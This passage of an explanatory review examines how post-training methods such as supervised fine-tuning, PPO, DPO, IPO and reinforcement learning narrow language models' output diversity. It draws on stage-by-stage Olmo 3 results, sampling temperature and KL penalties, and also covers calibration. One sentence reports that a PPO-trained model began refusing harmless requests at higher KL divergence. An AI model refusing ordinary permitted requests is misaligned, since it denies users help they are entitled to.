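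| Test prompts | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.246 | 0.216 | 0.260 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.261 | 0.195 | 0.308 |
| Sequential instructions | 0.211 | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.212 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.370 | 0.340 | 0.362 | 0.346 | 0.375 |

Janiak and colleagues write that every method except ORPO reduced this kind of diversity. Their figures support this for DPO and KTO, which score below the supervised model on all four sets. But PPO scores above the supervised model on two sets and about level with it on a third. PPO clearly narrowed the output only on summaries, where Kirk and colleagues also found narrowing. This match is only suggestive, because summaries made up less than 1% of the instruction data here.

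DPO's answers were closer together in meaning than the supervised model's on every test set, but they contained more distinct word sequences on every set too. Averaging the measures together cancels much of this. The combined diversity scores on AlpacaFarm run only from 0.459 to 0.485, and on that basis the methods look alike. (The combined scores are also lower than the plain average of the three measures printed beside them, perhaps because of a weighting step, so the separate measures are the safer ones to read.)

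The differences are small. Averaged over the four sets, DPO's embedding distance was 6% below the supervised model's and PPO's was 1% below. This doesn't show that PPO generally reduces diversity less than DPO, because the researchers did not match the two methods on KL divergence. They tuned PPO to keep its divergence below 6, since the model began refusing harmless requests beyond that. PPO might have lost more diversity at a higher divergence.

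### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues followed output variety through training to see when it disappeared, which comparing finished models can't show. They could do this because the developers of Olmo 3 release the model after every stage, along with the data. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values.

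Two of the lineages, Think and Instruct, go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. Think learns to reason at length before answering, and its 2.3 million supervised examples come from just two teacher models. Instruct answers directly, and its 2.2 million supervised examples come from several sources. The table shows how much embedding distance changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the tasks.

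| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In the Instruct row, the supervised stage started from the Think model rather than the base model. The Think model had just finished its own supervised stage, with 38% of the original variety. Supervised training on broader data raised that to 62%, then DPO cut it to 39% and reinforcement learning to 34%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore caused both the largest loss in this family and the only large recovery.

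DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity Think had left and more than a third of what Instruct had left. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the earlier stage. They argue that Think's diversity had already collapsed, so its preferred and dispreferred answers were both close to what it usually wrote, which left DPO little to change. They didn't test this by giving both models the same pairs. Instruct's DPO data had extra multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model, which may explain part of the difference.

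The averages also cover a wide spread between tasks.

| Embedding distance | Base | Think: supervised, DPO, final | Instruct: supervised, DPO, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090, 0.064, 0.092 | 0.282, 0.083, 0.081 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.061, 0.052, 0.051 | 0.105, 0.141, 0.078 |
| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.109, 0.081, 0.117 | 0.112, 0.095, 0.093 |
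| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.240, 0.205, 0.199 | 0.276, 0.225, 0.202 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100, 0.089, 0.091 | 0.141, 0.096, 0.090 |

On news summaries, DPO removed 71% of the variety that remained after Instruct. On school mathematics, DPO increased variety, but the reinforcement learning that followed reduced it to below its level before DPO.

The reinforcement learning stage used a version of GRPO with rewards from automatic checks and no KL penalty, so these results don't measure RLHF. They do show that reinforcement learning need not destroy variety. In a third lineage, RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, and these versions kept on average 93% of the base model's variety. They also improved much less, solving between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.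 Their stories were no better than the base model's.

The trained models' outputs varied less in meaning but often more in wording. On stories, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the effective number of distinct stories in a batch of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The base model may have scored low on wording because it repeated itself within a story. A language model judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so either is a better choice for someone who wants a single story.

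Logical disagreement fell less than embedding distance. On contested values, Think's answers still contradicted one another on balance, although their embeddings had become similar. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think was expressing different positions or was incoherent. Instruct's answers no longer contradicted one another on balance.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

A model's outputs become less diverse when it stops making varied mistakes, and this loss is not a problem. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss comes from removing errors, using six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, once over all the answers and once over only the correct ones. If the distance fell by 0.10 over all answers and by 0.06 over the correct ones, for example, 60% of the loss would be narrowing among correct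 answers and the rest would come from removing errors.

By this measure, narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the loss of diversity on IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable constraints such as format. The share was between 57% and 64% in mathematics. On two sets of short programming problems, it was 38% (MBPP) and under 10% (HumanEval). Training therefore both removes useful variety and weeds out bad answers, in proportions that depend on the task.

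The split probably understates the narrowing. A prompt counts towards the second measure only if the model gave at least two correct answers to it. The base model meets that condition on fewer prompts, most likely the easier ones, where correct answers tend to resemble each other. The comparison therefore leaves out the base model's variety on harder prompts, which a trained model can solve repeatedly.

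Embedding distance may also miss differences between programs that do the same job, so the researchers added a structural measure that compares the parts into which Python breaks the code. Think's correct HumanEval programs scored 0.53 on this measure, against 0.89 for the base model's correct MBPP programs. Because the two scores come from different problem sets, the gap is only weak evidence that code loses more diversity than embeddings suggest.

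Variety among correct answers is useful when a developer samples many answers and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, a majority vote of 16 answers added 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy and 0.4 to Think's. Most of that difference arose because Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for Think with its reasoning switched off, which had half as much variety among its correct answers.

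### Whether DPO is the culprit

Other studies attribute the loss of diversity to different training stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), who found the steepest fall at the DPO stage in story writing, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), who traced the fall to the reward stage in creative tasks, and Dang and colleagues (2025), who traced it to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning.

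These results are consistent with one another if the data matter as much as the method. In Olmo 3 Instruct, supervised fine-tuning halved the base model's variety on stories, and DPO then removed only another 9% of the original amount. DPO is therefore not always the main cause of lost variety in story writing. But if the developers had started DPO from a more varied supervised model, it might well have caused the largest drop, as it did in Instruct's news summaries.

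The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is clearer. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four models gave answers that were too uniform. On a typical question, people's answers spanned 1.6 to 2.9 times as many effective choices as the model's. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level of variety. On programming problems, some models began with too much variety and others with too little, and training moved both groups towards the human level.

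This follows from their theory, in which the gap between the model's and the target's probability of coincidence can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If supervised training brings that divergence down to 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning thus has no inherent tendency to make outputs more alike. A model that learns its data well ends up about as varied as the data, which for Think were the output of two teacher models.

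A developer can easily try adding examples from more sources, but that may not be enough. Instruct had the broader examples, yet it ended up slightly less varied than Think after DPO and reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply a model's outputs narrow, but not how narrow they end up. However, they compared only two lineages, one of which started from an intermediate stage of the other, so their results can't establish a general lower limit on diversity.

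### IPO on two measures

Shi and colleagues found that the entropy of the most likely next tokens, measured per prompt, rose and then fell under both DPO and IPO. They also counted distinct word sequences across prompts, and this count kept rising even as the entropy fell and the answers got worse. They attribute the continued rise to irrelevant or nonsensical tokens. A developer who tracked only this count would have mistaken the decline for progress.

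For the other measurement, Wang (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained Llama 3 8B with each method and checked how evenly its stories were spread over genres. The KL divergence from an even spread, which is lower when the spread is more even, was 0.170 for DPO and 0.125 for IPO. If there were ten genres and the divergence was averaged over the model's stories, these values would be equivalent to about 8.4 equally common genres for DPO and 8.8 for IPO.

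So IPO does slightly better on one task, possibly only because its constraint is tighter at a given β. Wang also tried versions of both losses that compare groups of answers instead of single ones. With groups of three, DPO's figure fell to 0.126, about as much improvement as switching to IPO gave. With groups of five, IPO's figure fell to 0.050.

### Whether a prompt can bring the variety back

A narrow range of default answers matters less if users can get other answers by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether they can, using questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then asked new questions with either no guidance or an explicit instruction to answer from the other side.

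When the prompt gave no guidance, models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF mostly took the side that the training labels deliberately favoured, as expected. But they also became worse at taking the other side when instructed to, which they could do easily at first. This ability declined with more training and, under RLHF and DPO, with a weaker KL penalty. It declined later when models answered in their own words than when they picked from two options.

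In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested value. Much less often, it could identify the answer but still didn't give it. Further training on identification alone restored much of the lost ability and left most of the default preference in place, so the damage seems reparable without retraining the model's values.

Dierking and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1, so their results can't be used to rank the two methods. They also computed the RLHF objective exactly over the listed answers, without the sampling and clipping that PPO uses on free text.

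Karouzos and colleagues used a prompt that made the Think models answer without reasoning, to test whether the reasoning was reducing variety. They report that variety didn't recover on any task. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose substantially for both sets of news articles, but the quality of those summaries dropped sharply, so some of the added variety may come from bad summaries.

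### Sampling temperature

Temperature is the simplest control a user has over variety. The software divides the logarithm of each token's probability by the temperature before it draws the next token. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have 91% and 9% at 0.6, and at 0.1 the second is almost never drawn.

In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, temperature affected output diversity far more than the choice of training method did. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased the average embedding distance from 0.09 to 0.28 for the supervised model and from 0.09 to 0.26 for the DPO model. Answers became less concise but no less factually accurate, and the DPO model stayed about as safe.

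Raising the sampling temperature can't always restore variety lost in training. If training has pushed one token to 99.9% and its only sensible alternative to 0.1%, a temperature of 1.5 still leaves the first at 99%. Higher temperatures make the alternative more likely, but they do the same for senseless tokens. Verine and colleagues (2025), cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that temperature can't recover variety lost in training. This is consistent with the LLaMA-7B finding if that model had lost little variety to begin with.

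Sampling temperature also affects the measured loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1. Using the same temperature for every model isolates the effect of training. At its recommended setting, the base model would probably have produced more varied output, so the drop after training would have been larger.

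Changing the training penalty is another way to increase output diversity, and Wang measured the trade-offs. He trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues with DPO and with versions of DPO that replace its reverse KL penalty, then sampled 25 answers per prompt.

| Penalty | Preferred answer ranked first | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
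| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two directions of KL, added a little variety here with almost no loss of accuracy in ranking the pairs. Forward KL added much more variety, but the resulting policy ranked the pairs only slightly better than chance. A policy that has learned so little from its labels would be expected to keep its variety.

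### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in a hundred predictions and gets 70 of them right has an error of 0.20 on those predictions.

Wang notes that the evidence that RLHF harms calibration comes largely from OpenAI, which reported in 2023 that RLHF had made GPT-4's calibration worse. He measured how DPO affected the calibration of Pythia 2.8B. He gave the model a prompt with two answers from Anthropic's dialogues and used the relative probability of the answers as its confidence about which one people had preferred. The calibration error grew during training, but it grew less with a larger β.

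The calibration error grew only modestly relative to its starting level. For ordinary DPO, the plotted values run from about 0.34 to 0.38, so the model was badly calibrated on this test before DPO had done much. The test also concerns people's preferences between two texts, so a model could do poorly on it and still be well calibrated on questions about dates or sums.

Wang also proves that calibration can't change much if the policy stays close to the reference model. The calibration error can grow by at most 2 × √(2 × KL), averaged over prompts. This supports using a KL penalty in principle, but the bound is informative only at small divergences. Calibration error can't exceed 1, and the bound already reaches 1 at a divergence of 0.125. At 6, the limit that Janiak and colleagues set for PPO, the bound is 6.9.

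Agreement between repeated answers is another common stand-in for confidence, but it becomes less informative as a model's outputs narrow. Sixteen near-identical answers provide little more evidence than one. Karouzos and colleagues show that agreement can mislead on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Taking the majority of 16 answers made every model less accurate there than using a single answer generated by always choosing the most likely token. This was true even of the base model, so preference training didn't create the problem. But when a misconception is a model's most common answer, further narrowing makes the model repeat it more consistently.
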